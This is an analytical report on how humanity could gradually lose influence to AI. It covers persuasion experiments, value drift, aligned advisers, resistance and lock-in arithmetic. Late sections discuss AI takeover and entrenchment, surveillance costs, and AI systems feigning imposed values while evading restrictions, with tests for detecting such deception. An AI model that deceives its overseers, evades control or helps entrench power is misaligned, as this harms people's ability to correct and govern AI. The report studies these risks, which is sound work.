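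*Considerations on Cultural Drift* accepts much of Hanson's diagnosis but doubts the forecast that innovation will collapse. Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson uses, says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd, who studies cultural evolution, thinks universities and other research institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. AI could also do research if the population shrank.

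Even if Hanson is wrong about the consequences, he shows that people don't choose their values very freely even in a society without AI. A fair estimate of AI's effect on values would compare it with the drift that fashion, advertising and status already cause.

AI could lead more people to make the same mistakes about their culture's norms. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson observes that people often learn a general norm by watching particular behaviour and guessing the rule behind it. If many people guess independently, their errors partly cancel out. The average of 10,000 independent guesses typically has about a hundredth of the error of a single guess. The errors do not cancel if everyone learns from the same film or song, nor would they if everyone asked the same chatbot.

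### Experiments on persuasion and sameness

To measure how much AI can change what people think, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typically chatted by text for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their chat partner, either an AI or a human, tried to persuade them, and the researchers did not tell them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

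In the first experiment, elite debaters moved people by 8.3 percentage points compared with the control group, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching from a tool that showed them what the AI would have said did not significantly improve their results. In a separate experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

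AI seems to have won mainly by giving people more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a partner had made more inaccurate claims. This complicates the distinction between reasons and pressure, because someone who changes their mind after hearing 37 apparent facts will feel that they had reasons, even if many of the facts were false.

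Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations.

One conversation is therefore unlikely to change a society's values, but people may talk to AI every day. If the lasting effects of each conversation added up, five conversations on the same subject could move someone by nearly ten points. Hackenburg and colleagues have not tested whether they do. They studied policy opinions among paid volunteers, and a person's view on a tax may be easier to change than their view of what they owe their parents. The effects of AIs that argue opposite sides might also cancel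 out, unless the companies that supply them decide which positions they will argue for.

AI can also influence people without trying to persuade them. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about cultural topics such as food and festivals, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians.

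Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a related effect in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, an experiment in which some people writing very short stories could ask GPT-4 for ideas. Readers rated these people's stories as better on average, and less creative writers gained most, but the stories resembled one another more than those written without AI. Each writer had a good reason to accept help, even though readers got less variety.

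These two experiments show how small, helpful suggestions can push many people in the same direction without anyone choosing that direction. They involved short writing sessions, so they don't show that people's values became more alike. Different AI models or more personal settings might restore some variety.

### Why approval can be misleading

Suppose that in 2030, 80% of a country's citizens say they would never accept a government they could not vote out. Thirty years later, an AI administration that nobody can remove runs the country, and 85% of citizens approve of it. Measured by satisfaction alone, this outcome would be a great success, even though most citizens in 2030 had said they would never accept it.

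Citizens may have learned that the administration governs better than politicians did. They may instead have spent 30 years with dramas, schoolbooks and AI advisers that presented elections as a nuisance. Or the people who valued elections may have died, while younger people never experienced them. Any of the three could produce the same 85%, but only the first is clearly moral learning. If citizens also stop wanting any way to remove the administration, value drift could help make their loss of influence permanent.

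People's own reports are a poor guide to which explanation is right. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Both studies suggest that people can be pleased with an influence that has misled them, though neither was about satisfaction with a government.

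Public approval of AI government should still count as some evidence against the claim that people have been disempowered. If complaints were treated as proof of lost influence and contentment as proof of manipulation by AI, no evidence could count against that claim. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and citizens in 2060 would know things about AI government that nobody knows now. Whether their contentment would make the arrangement acceptable is a separate moral question.

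Researchers could look for evidence beyond approval alone. They could compare citizens who get most of their news from AI with similar citizens who don't, or ask people to explain the best case for elections before they answer. They could also have a random half of respondents spend a week with human advocates of elections. A ten-point drop in approval would prove little, since Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters moved people almost that far in one conversation. A large drop that lasted for a year would suggest that many citizens had approved of the administration without seriously considering an alternative.

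## Whether voters, aligned AI advisers and public resistance would correct the course

Citizens who came to want an AI administration gone would still need a way to remove it. They could vote, sue, strike, or ask their own AI systems what to do. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because losing influence in one part of society can weaken the other parts people would use to regain it.

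### Losses that spread

People rely on the state to restrain companies and on public opinion to restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these connections can also spread harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Firms run largely by AI would have the same reason to spend their profits seeking looser rules and favourable media coverage, and they might find opportunities that human managers miss.

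But the tobacco companies eventually lost much of this fight. Governments taxed cigarettes and banned advertising, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to less than 12% in 2022. So connections between the economy, state and culture can also repair damage, but this repair took half a century and depended on human doctors, jurors and officials.

Simple arithmetic shows what the pessimistic argument requires. Suppose that people start with 100 points of influence and lose 10 of them in the economy, and that each lost point leads to the loss of g more points elsewhere. The total loss is

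10 × (1 + g + g² + …) = 10 / (1 − g), if g is less than 1.

If g is 0.5, the decline stops after people have lost 20 points in all, but if g is 0.9, they lose all 100. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if g is close to 1 or above it, and nobody has measured anything like g.

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* describes how g could become so high. In a disempowerment spiral, an ongoing threat reduces people's capacity to respond to it. For example, a criminal gang can gain control of a city by intimidating witnesses, bribing the police and building a reputation that keeps everyone else quiet, so that each success leaves fewer people able to prevent the next.

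The post divides a society's capacity to respond to problems into reasoning, implementation and coordination. In a society that delegates heavily to AI, citizens might not notice the problem because AI writes their news. They might notice it but have no officials who can change the systems, or have capable officials but distrust one another too much to agree on what to change. Damage to this capacity often exposes a society to many different problems, much as HIV leaves people vulnerable to infections that a healthy body would defeat.

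People can also pass the point of no return long before they lose everything. A country at war passes it when it can no longer replace its weapons because it has lost too many factories, even if its army is still fighting. Likewise, a society might pass it while elections still change some policies, and probably nobody would know at the time.

The post says it has no tight argument that most existential risks work this way. In most of its examples, resistance fails, but immune systems defeat most infections and many people leave cults. Spirals explain how people could fail to stop something they don't want, but the examples don't show how often that happens.

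### The case that aligned AI would be enough

The strongest opposing case assumes that developers solve alignment, meaning that AI reliably does what its users intend. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic whom commenters call Tom, argues that people would then lose their wages, but some would still own capital, which AI would invest for them. Companies would keep making what people want, including films and news, because people would have the money. Presidents and chief executives would keep their formal powers and could ask a truthful AI whether their plans would make them lose those powers. They would have every reason to change any plan that would.

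Tom thinks they could also agree to do so, because only a few states and companies lead in AI. The slow pace would give people years to understand the problem, and AI could help them solve it. He adds that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *Who's in Charge?* likewise doesn't treat deferring to AI as a problem in itself.

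A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger hold a similar view, that gradual disempowerment is a problem but not really an existential threat by itself.

The case rests on four assumptions:

- People can get AI advisers that serve them rather than the advisers' suppliers.
- People ask these advisers about threats to their influence and accept unwelcome answers.
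- People who act on the advice don't lose out to competitors who ignore it.
- Votes, shares and court rulings still change what AI-run organisations do.

### Getting honest advice and using it

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that aligned advisers are the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that governments would let everyone have them. Most people agree that AI shouldn't help anyone build a bomb, but a government would also have a reason to stop AI from helping citizens organise a protest that could bring the government down. Officials might then use AI that does whatever they ask, while citizens get a restricted version.

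Users can also lose control over a product while it gets better. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of spam filtering, which cleared most junk from people's inboxes but left them unable to affect how it works or changes. An AI adviser could likewise improve every year without its users having any say in how it does so.

Tom considers a more extreme version, in which no company offers AI that tells the truth about where society is heading, because such AI would make the company look bad. He doubts this would happen. AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Companies' employees would also want honest answers. These reasons are more reassuring about employees and heads of state than about people who use a free chatbot.

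People may not want to hear what an honest adviser would tell them. Someone can tell an AI never to mention politics, and an AI that does what its user wants will obey. When Tom tries to make the best case for the danger, he imagines people who take warnings as attacks on their side and choose AI that is accurate about everything they can check but plays down distant risks.

Tom's argument that people's money would protect their culture is also open to question. In the comments on his notes, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that culture largely determines what consumers want. The co-author mentions anonymous accounts, run by people with very little money in India and Pakistan, that influence right-wing debate in the United States and the opinions of a billionaire. Tom answers that people would own the AI systems that produce culture.

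Another commenter argues that the French court read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because no writer who flattered the aristocracy was as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Then, even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of the AI that produces content, their work might be about as engaging as the other 99%, and people could choose what they preferred. This is a reasonable hope if people see both kinds of content, but whoever runs the recommendation system decides whether they do.

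### Competition and coordination

An AI can serve its user faithfully and still reduce other people's options. In an example from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few available meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to organise their work. Nobody intends any harm, and aligning the assistant more closely with the manager wouldn't help.

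In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects competition to force companies and states to let AI act without human approval. He calls this the baseline scenario even if developers align AI with its users. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom he quotes, considers "checks and balances forever" far more likely, since AI systems in China and America would have little reason to work together against people. Mowshowitz replies that people can lose control even if AI systems don't work together, and that people would have to coordinate to keep it.

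Tom has a good answer to the claim that competition forces people to give up control. An owner can let an AI make as much money as possible without supervision and still receive the profits, so the owner doesn't have to fall behind. Like loyal AI managers in general, this arrangement helps only people who own capital.

Competition between states is harder to escape. Tom thinks it would probably be a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can punish the other later for breaking an agreement. Suppose that two states agree to keep people in charge of their armies. Each gains R a year while both comply and P a year once both have stopped. A state that breaks the agreement gains T for one year, and then the other state stops complying too. If each state values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's, complying pays when

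δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

If R is 3, P is 1 and T is 5, the threshold is 0.5, which patient governments could meet. If T is 20, the threshold rises to about 0.89. If one breach wins the whole contest, nobody can punish it later, so this way of enforcing the agreement fails. The chances of coordination therefore depend heavily on how decisive a short lead in AI would be.

Tom also gives a reason a treaty might be hard to check. To trust another country's AI, a state might need its own AI to inspect all the code and data used to build it. The other country would refuse, because the inspecting AI, which nobody has verified either, might pass on its secrets.

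It is unclear whether better advice would solve such problems. Duvenaud compares them to the approach of a world war, when everyone can see the war coming but their attempts to prevent it add to the danger. He expects AI to help people see what is happening and coordinate, but also to strengthen the incentives that push them apart, and he doesn't know which effect will be stronger. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) considers the argument that users, regulators and markets will reject AI systems that fail to cooperate. It accepts that competition can favour cooperation, but only under certain conditions.

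### Whether formal powers would still work

A vote or a share protects people only if organisations still respond to it. The co-author who replied to Tom cites His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, Britain's tax authority, as an example of power that has become purely formal. Kings once had a say in customs duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect the duties in the king's name, but he now has little say in how they raise or use the money.

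Another commenter objects that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully after seeing what happened to monarchs who resisted, including Louis XVI of France. If AI followed this pattern, it would seize some countries by force and others would then surrender. The objection is convincing as history. The monarchy shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing their power, but it does not show that they would fail to notice the loss.

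The co-author also asks whose wishes a government's AI would follow. If it served the institution, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which citizens and much of the state would resist. Tom asks why officials who foresaw the first problem wouldn't change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

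### What people mean by "aligned"

Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. The co-author grants that alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment if it meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but that definition makes the claim almost true by definition. The two sides disagree about weaker kinds of alignment.

| Whose wishes the AI follows | What could still go wrong |
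|---|---|
| Its developer's or owner's | People who own no AI depend on those who do |
| Each user's | Users compete, or don't want to hear warnings |
| An institution's | The institution pursues growth or power for its own sake |
| Humanity's as a whole, on reflection | Little, if anyone can build it |

They also mean different things by "disempowerment". Tom doubts that *all* humans would lose power if developers solved alignment. He agrees that a few owners, executives and officials might end up with nearly all the power, but he calls that power concentration. By this report's definition, humanity as a group would still have lost its influence, so his argument is much less reassuring for most voters than it seems.

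The remaining disagreements are factual. Nobody knows whether smarter advisers make it easier to reach agreements, how much a firm or army loses by keeping people in charge, or whether companies will sell honest advice to everyone. Researchers could study all three on a small scale now, for example by giving AI advisers to groups in bargaining experiments.

### Backlash and conflict

Both sides of this debate pay more attention to advice and incentives than to public anger. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, people mostly look on as society slides towards catastrophe. Jedlička argues that disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

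People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, people who believe that AI is about to take control may strike, riot or elect a government that restricts it. Jedlička calls the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development the "social singularity". Warnings about disempowerment could then help prevent it by provoking these reactions.

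He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and an opposition of people who have lost jobs or autonomy. People attached to AI companions could join the loyalists, and people who resent being steered by AI could join the opposition. He also expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and the Communist Party keeps tight control of China's economy. That would make a global loss of influence less likely.

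The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss checks and balances, protest and revolution. They think AI would weaken all of these, so the disagreement is about how strong resistance would be. In the earlier arithmetic, an initial loss of 10 points grows to 100 if each lost point leads to the loss of 0.9 more. If each lost point also provoked resistance that won back 0.3, the total loss would be 25.

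Resistance to AI has so far worked best where companies still needed the people resisting. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI, and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. The studios needed scripts and could not yet get good ones from AI. By contrast, hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices in 2025 did not stop the companies from developing more powerful systems.

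Local campaigns against data centres have had a more direct effect. The research project Data Center Watch counted $98 billion worth of American projects that opponents helped block or delay between late March and June 2025, but companies can often build elsewhere. In 2026, some opponents have also tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, but expects them to grow if people keep losing work, especially because many of those affected are skilled professionals who can organise well.

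One of his historical examples, the Swing Riots, shows what resistance can achieve and where it might fail. In 1830, English farm labourers began destroying threshing machines, which were taking their main winter work. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Even so, the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the same scale. The Luddites, who had attacked textile machinery two decades earlier, had much less lasting success.

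The difference is probably partly due to how profitable the machines were. Textile machinery was very profitable, but farm wages were so low that a threshing machine saved many farmers little. Some farmers even sympathised with the rioters. AI that could do most work would be more like the textile machinery. Voters have also stopped a technology peacefully. In 1978, Austrians narrowly voted against opening a nuclear power station that was already built, and it never opened. But Austria could get its electricity in other ways, while a country that gave up AI when its neighbours did not might fall behind them.

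These cases suggest that Jedlička is right to expect resistance, and that its success will depend on its timing. He allows that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. By then, protesters might have lost most of the means to win. He also notes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

### Estimates of likelihood

The best-known surveys of experts do not estimate the chance that people will live comfortably without influence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. When asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", respondents gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of about 16%. A narrower version of the question, which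 counted only cases where people failed to control AI, had a median of 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the wording probably affected the answers.

The survey question combines extinction and disempowerment, which are very different outcomes. One researcher might answer 5% and mean only extinction, while another might reach 5% by giving extinction 1% and disempowerment 4%. A third might see a 30% chance that people end up powerless but comfortable, yet also answer 5% because he leaves out outcomes he considers less severe than extinction. The survey therefore doesn't give an upper limit for the probability of the comfortable outcome. AI researchers also have no special expertise in how governments and economies respond to pressure.

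The philosopher Leonard Dung similarly groups extinction with other forms of disempowerment. In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, he argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His argument relies partly on alignment being a hard technical problem, so it has little bearing on a world in which developers have solved it.

Some individuals have given estimates closer to the question, though these are personal judgements. In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, Paul Christiano gave a 22% probability of an AI takeover and an 11% probability that most people would die because of one. These figures imply an 11% chance of a takeover that most people survive, though not necessarily in comfort. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete. He warned that his numbers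 changed from day to day.

Tom guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Someone who gave those two dangers a combined 20% chance would give this one about 2%. Duvenaud is more worried. Robert Wiblin, summarizing the August 2025 interview, wrote that Duvenaud sees a "high risk" but gave no number. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a gradual loss of control that ends in something faster, such as a coup, so it is hard to give the gradual route its own probability.

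A better survey would ask separately whether people will be alive, whether they will live well, and whether they will still be able to remove whoever governs them. It would also specify how long a loss of influence must last to count as permanent.

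## What could make the loss permanent

A loss of influence is permanent if people have no realistic way left to reverse it. A society might reach that point within a year of losing control, or it might still recover after a century. Whether the loss lasts depends on how likely people are to regain influence in each future year. Writers on the long-term future discuss this as "lock-in".

### What exactly is locked in

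*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) calls a feature of the world stable if it will very probably last for a very long time. A feature becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. Human extinction is one example.

The philosopher Toby Ord described lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because whether change is possible depends on who would make it. A dictator who could restore elections tomorrow may not want to, and may have trained a successor who agrees. The dictatorship will then probably last, even though it could be changed.

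Losing control can lock in a set of goals, or it can lock in only people's exclusion from decisions while the goals keep changing. In an imaginary country of the first kind, an AI administration enforces a charter from 2050 that puts safety first and income second, and nobody can amend it. In a country of the second kind, AI-run agencies favour economic growth for 30 years, then restoring forests, then building in space. People there live comfortably throughout, but nobody asks them about any of these changes.

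Value drift and lock-in can occur together in both countries. In the second, the goals drift while the exclusion lasts, and in the first, the charter stays the same while people's values move away from it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* warns that values built into government systems in 2026 could outlast the moral views that produced them. Drift can also cause lock-in, because people who gradually stop wanting a say will not try to get one back.

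Finnveden and colleagues point out that a very stable institution could still let people change it, by resisting every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. They think this might be good because it could protect democracy or basic rights for a very long time.

### The arithmetic of reversal

Let h be the chance in any one year that people regain their influence. If h stays constant, the chance that they are still powerless after T years is

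P(T) = e^(−hT).

| Yearly chance of reversal (h) | Still powerless after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0 |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 0.000001% | Almost 100% | 99.999% | 99% |

The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses similar reasoning to ask whether anything people do now can affect the far future. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his work uses the term "exogenous nullifying events" for events that could wipe out such effects.

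If h, the yearly chance that people regain influence, stays constant above zero, the loss will end given enough time. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) shows that anything, from a computer file to a civilisation, has some chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risk of ending falls towards zero fast enough. If h starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the total risk over all future years equals that of ten years at 1%, which leaves a 90% chance that people never regain influence. If h shrinks by only a hundredth each year, the total risk equals that of 100 years at 1%, and the chance is 37%.

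If h declines more slowly, recovery is certain eventually, but perhaps not soon enough to matter. For example, if h is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third and so on, there is an 87% chance that people are still powerless after a million years.

History gives a rough idea of how often governments fall. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age, which is consistent with a constant h. According to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, the data covered 41 empires, which lasted 220 years on average. At the implied risk of about 0.45% a year, about 1% of empires would survive for 1,000 years. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* describes a larger study, of 324 premodern states, in which the risk rose steeply for about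 two centuries and then levelled off. The two studies' results differ for young states, but neither study found that the risk keeps falling as states get older, which would have to happen for any state to last forever.

But people's exclusion can last much longer than any particular government, because a government's fall often leaves ordinary people with no more influence than before, for example when one empire conquers another. If only one collapse in ten gave people a say, h would be about 0.045% a year. The chance that people were still powerless after 1,000 years would then be about 63%, although four or five regimes would typically have fallen by then.

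### How AI could preserve an institution's goals

Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI could bring h close to zero for an institution meant to last. Such an institution would have to preserve a record of its goals, carry them out faithfully and protect itself from anyone trying to destroy it.

Written records preserve goals badly. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think about embryo research, for example. An AI system that had discussed thousands of borderline cases with an institution's founders could judge new cases roughly as they would have. A digital copy of a founder's mind could do the same, if anyone learns to make one.

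Computers can protect such a record by storing several copies and using whatever most of them contain. If each copy has a 1% chance of developing an error at a given place in the record between checks, a majority of three copies is wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping the copies in different locations protects the record from a local fire or earthquake.

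In one of Eubanks's examples, each copy of some data independently has a 50% chance of failing each year, and the owner replaces lost copies and adds one more every year. The data then has about a 29% chance of lasting forever. But a constant yearly risk of losing every copy at once, however small, reduces that chance to zero. In an AI-run state, such a risk might come from a flaw that every copy of the software shares.

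The institution needs reliable staff to carry out its goals. Human officials also want status, money and safety, but developers might design AI officials to pursue only the institution's goals. This would require them to solve the alignment problem, though Finnveden and colleagues think an easier version would be enough, because the systems would need only human-level ability and goals close to the founders'. An institution strong enough to ban rival AI could also use slow and expensive methods to check its own.

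The institution's AI officials would still have to learn about the world, which might change what they value. To keep their values fixed, the institution could often reset them to an earlier, tested state. A system that had managed a port for ten years might need a fresh copy of the original to approve its major decisions. In a difficult case, the institution could start many copies, give them the evidence in different orders and follow the majority. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court. A very cautious institution could also ban any philosophy or research that might change its officials' minds.

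Finally, the institution must survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing its permanent collapse. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37% chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. An AI-run state could have better odds because it doesn't need crops and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun.

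The institution could also afford to watch everyone. In 2022, renting computers with at least roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost nearly $88,000 a year. If prices fell only sixfold each decade, the slow end of the historical range that Finnveden and colleagues give, it would cost about $400 a year after 30 years. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space.

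### Why past governments did not last

The long record of fallen governments seems to count against all this. Finnveden and colleagues reply that most of the causes could disappear.

| Cause of instability | Past example | How it could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in defeat after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
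| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the direction of the Soviet Union and China | AI officials don't age, and better medicine might stop rulers from ageing |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | A dominant state could stay ahead of any group that an invention helped, and major inventions might eventually run out |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers have carried out coups or failed to stop them | Loyal AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials |

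AI alone does not remove the first cause, because countries would still have to unite or one would have to dominate the rest. Foreign countries can also weaken a government without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

The second cause may matter less than it seems. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China, but Finnveden and colleagues also cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. Most of the argument therefore depends on whether AI forces would stay loyal. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also expect that a regime could secure permanent loyalty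 much more easily from AI supporters than from people.

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and arm it. The second condition is very demanding, and Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. They also allow that most people might eventually reach similar views about what is good, in which case early choices would matter less.

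They consider the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but are less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals, because nobody can list every possible source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution willing to give up growth and discovery would rarely face anything new. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside contact with aliens.

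If developers fail to align AI, such an institution may be impossible, but that would not necessarily help people. Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems would probably rule the world instead.

### Early advantages that last

An event can have permanent effects even if society keeps changing afterwards. MacAskill calls this persistent path-dependence, which means that the event could easily have turned out differently, and its effects last for a meaningful part of civilisation's future and predictably change how good that future is likely to be. For example, the United States or China might dominate the world after developing superintelligent AI. Either country's government could change completely over the next thousand years, but which country won could still shape what followed.

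The division of space could make the loss permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles one first can keep it indefinitely. If star systems went to whoever reached them first, the most powerful groups at the time would get most of them, while an auction would favour the richest. This could happen soon after AI speeds up industry. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

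If people controlled 3% of the world's income when such an auction took place, they might get about 3% of the stars. Even if they regained the vote on Earth a century later, they would not get back the other 97%, and that loss could be permanent. But nobody knows whether space would favour defenders indefinitely. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers learned how to overcome them.

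Governments could also agree to give up their freedom to change course. Two countries that feared war might have AI-run armies enforce a treaty and refuse any later order to break it. The treaty might be good for both countries, but future voters could not repeal it.

A group that wants to keep power doesn't need all this technology at the start. If it can probably stay in power for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the group has a 90% chance of completing each stage, it has about a 35% chance of completing ten, which would take more than 10,000 years. But its chance of lasting forever is zero unless the later stages become safer. If the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

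MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that some effects could last, but finds no evidence that they would predictably make the future better or worse. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to improve the far future, but it doesn't make permanent disempowerment less likely, because people can permanently lose their influence even if nobody can predict what will replace it.

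### Whether AI values could shift or rivals intervene

Resets and tests might not keep AI officials loyal. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that advanced systems will pretend to hold values forced on them while looking for ways around the restrictions, and that they will reliably keep only values they hold for their own reasons. Eubanks adds that anything that survives through intelligence faces a further problem if it can modify itself. He connects this to Alan Turing's halting problem, which shows that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

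Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could detect disloyal AI by putting copies through simulated crises that they cannot distinguish from real ones, and by examining their internal computations for signs of deception. They admit that a system might misbehave only in situations that are too expensive or difficult to simulate, and that future AI may be hard to interpret.

Even if AI values shift, people may not regain any influence. An administration that lost interest in its charter might pursue something else without consulting anyone, so the first imaginary country would become like the second. *Against Coercion* is more hopeful, predicting that AI systems that value their own autonomy will respect human autonomy too, if people respect theirs. This would give people a way to regain a say in decisions, but it depends on AI systems developing values much like human ones.

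Rival institutions could also destabilize one another. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks whether several immortal powers with conflicting values might fight and evolve, which would leave the future about as open as the evolution of life on Earth. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill combines two different processes. In one, a single power takes over and stops all change, and in the other, many powers compete until the values best suited to competition become the most common.

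In response to the problem of rivals, MacAskill argues that strong defences could let them coexist indefinitely. If he is wrong, competition between them could overturn any particular set of values, but it would restore human influence only if a rival needed human support.

Having many separate countries would still give people more chances to regain control. If each of 100 countries independently had a 0.001% chance a year of returning power to its people, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did so within 1,000 years. Its example might then inspire others, as the example of richer countries once undermined faith in communism. However, if all 100 countries bought their AI from the same few companies, their chances would not be independent, because the same software might block reform in all of them.

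### Permanence without coercion

Dictators need loyal forces because many people would overthrow them if they could. A society that looks after its people well may not need such forces, since h can fall without anyone trying to lower it. One way to see this is to divide h into three parts:

h = (chance that enough people want change) × (chance that they can organise it) × (chance that it works).

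In a country that has recently lost control to AI, the yearly chances might be 20%, 50% and 10%, which makes h 1%. Over the next century, people get used to good services and fewer want change. Those who still want it no longer have the skills to run a government, and a failed attempt could disrupt systems that every household depends on. If each chance falls to a tenth of what it was, h falls to 0.001%, and the chance that people are still powerless after 1,000 years rises from 0.005% to 99%, even though nobody has been arrested or threatened. These percentages are invented, but they show how three moderate changes can combine into a very large one.

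Research on past states gives this some support. *Cliophysics*, a study of how long political systems last, suggests that their risk of failure can level off once a government absorbs its opponents or meets their demands, and that it rises again as the government loses legitimacy. The ecologist Marten Scheffer, who led the study of 324 states, says in a University of Exeter news release that perceived unfairness and scarcity may still cause discontent and violence. Secure welfare would remove much of the scarcity, but people might still think it unfair that they had no say, or that a few owners received far more than everyone else.

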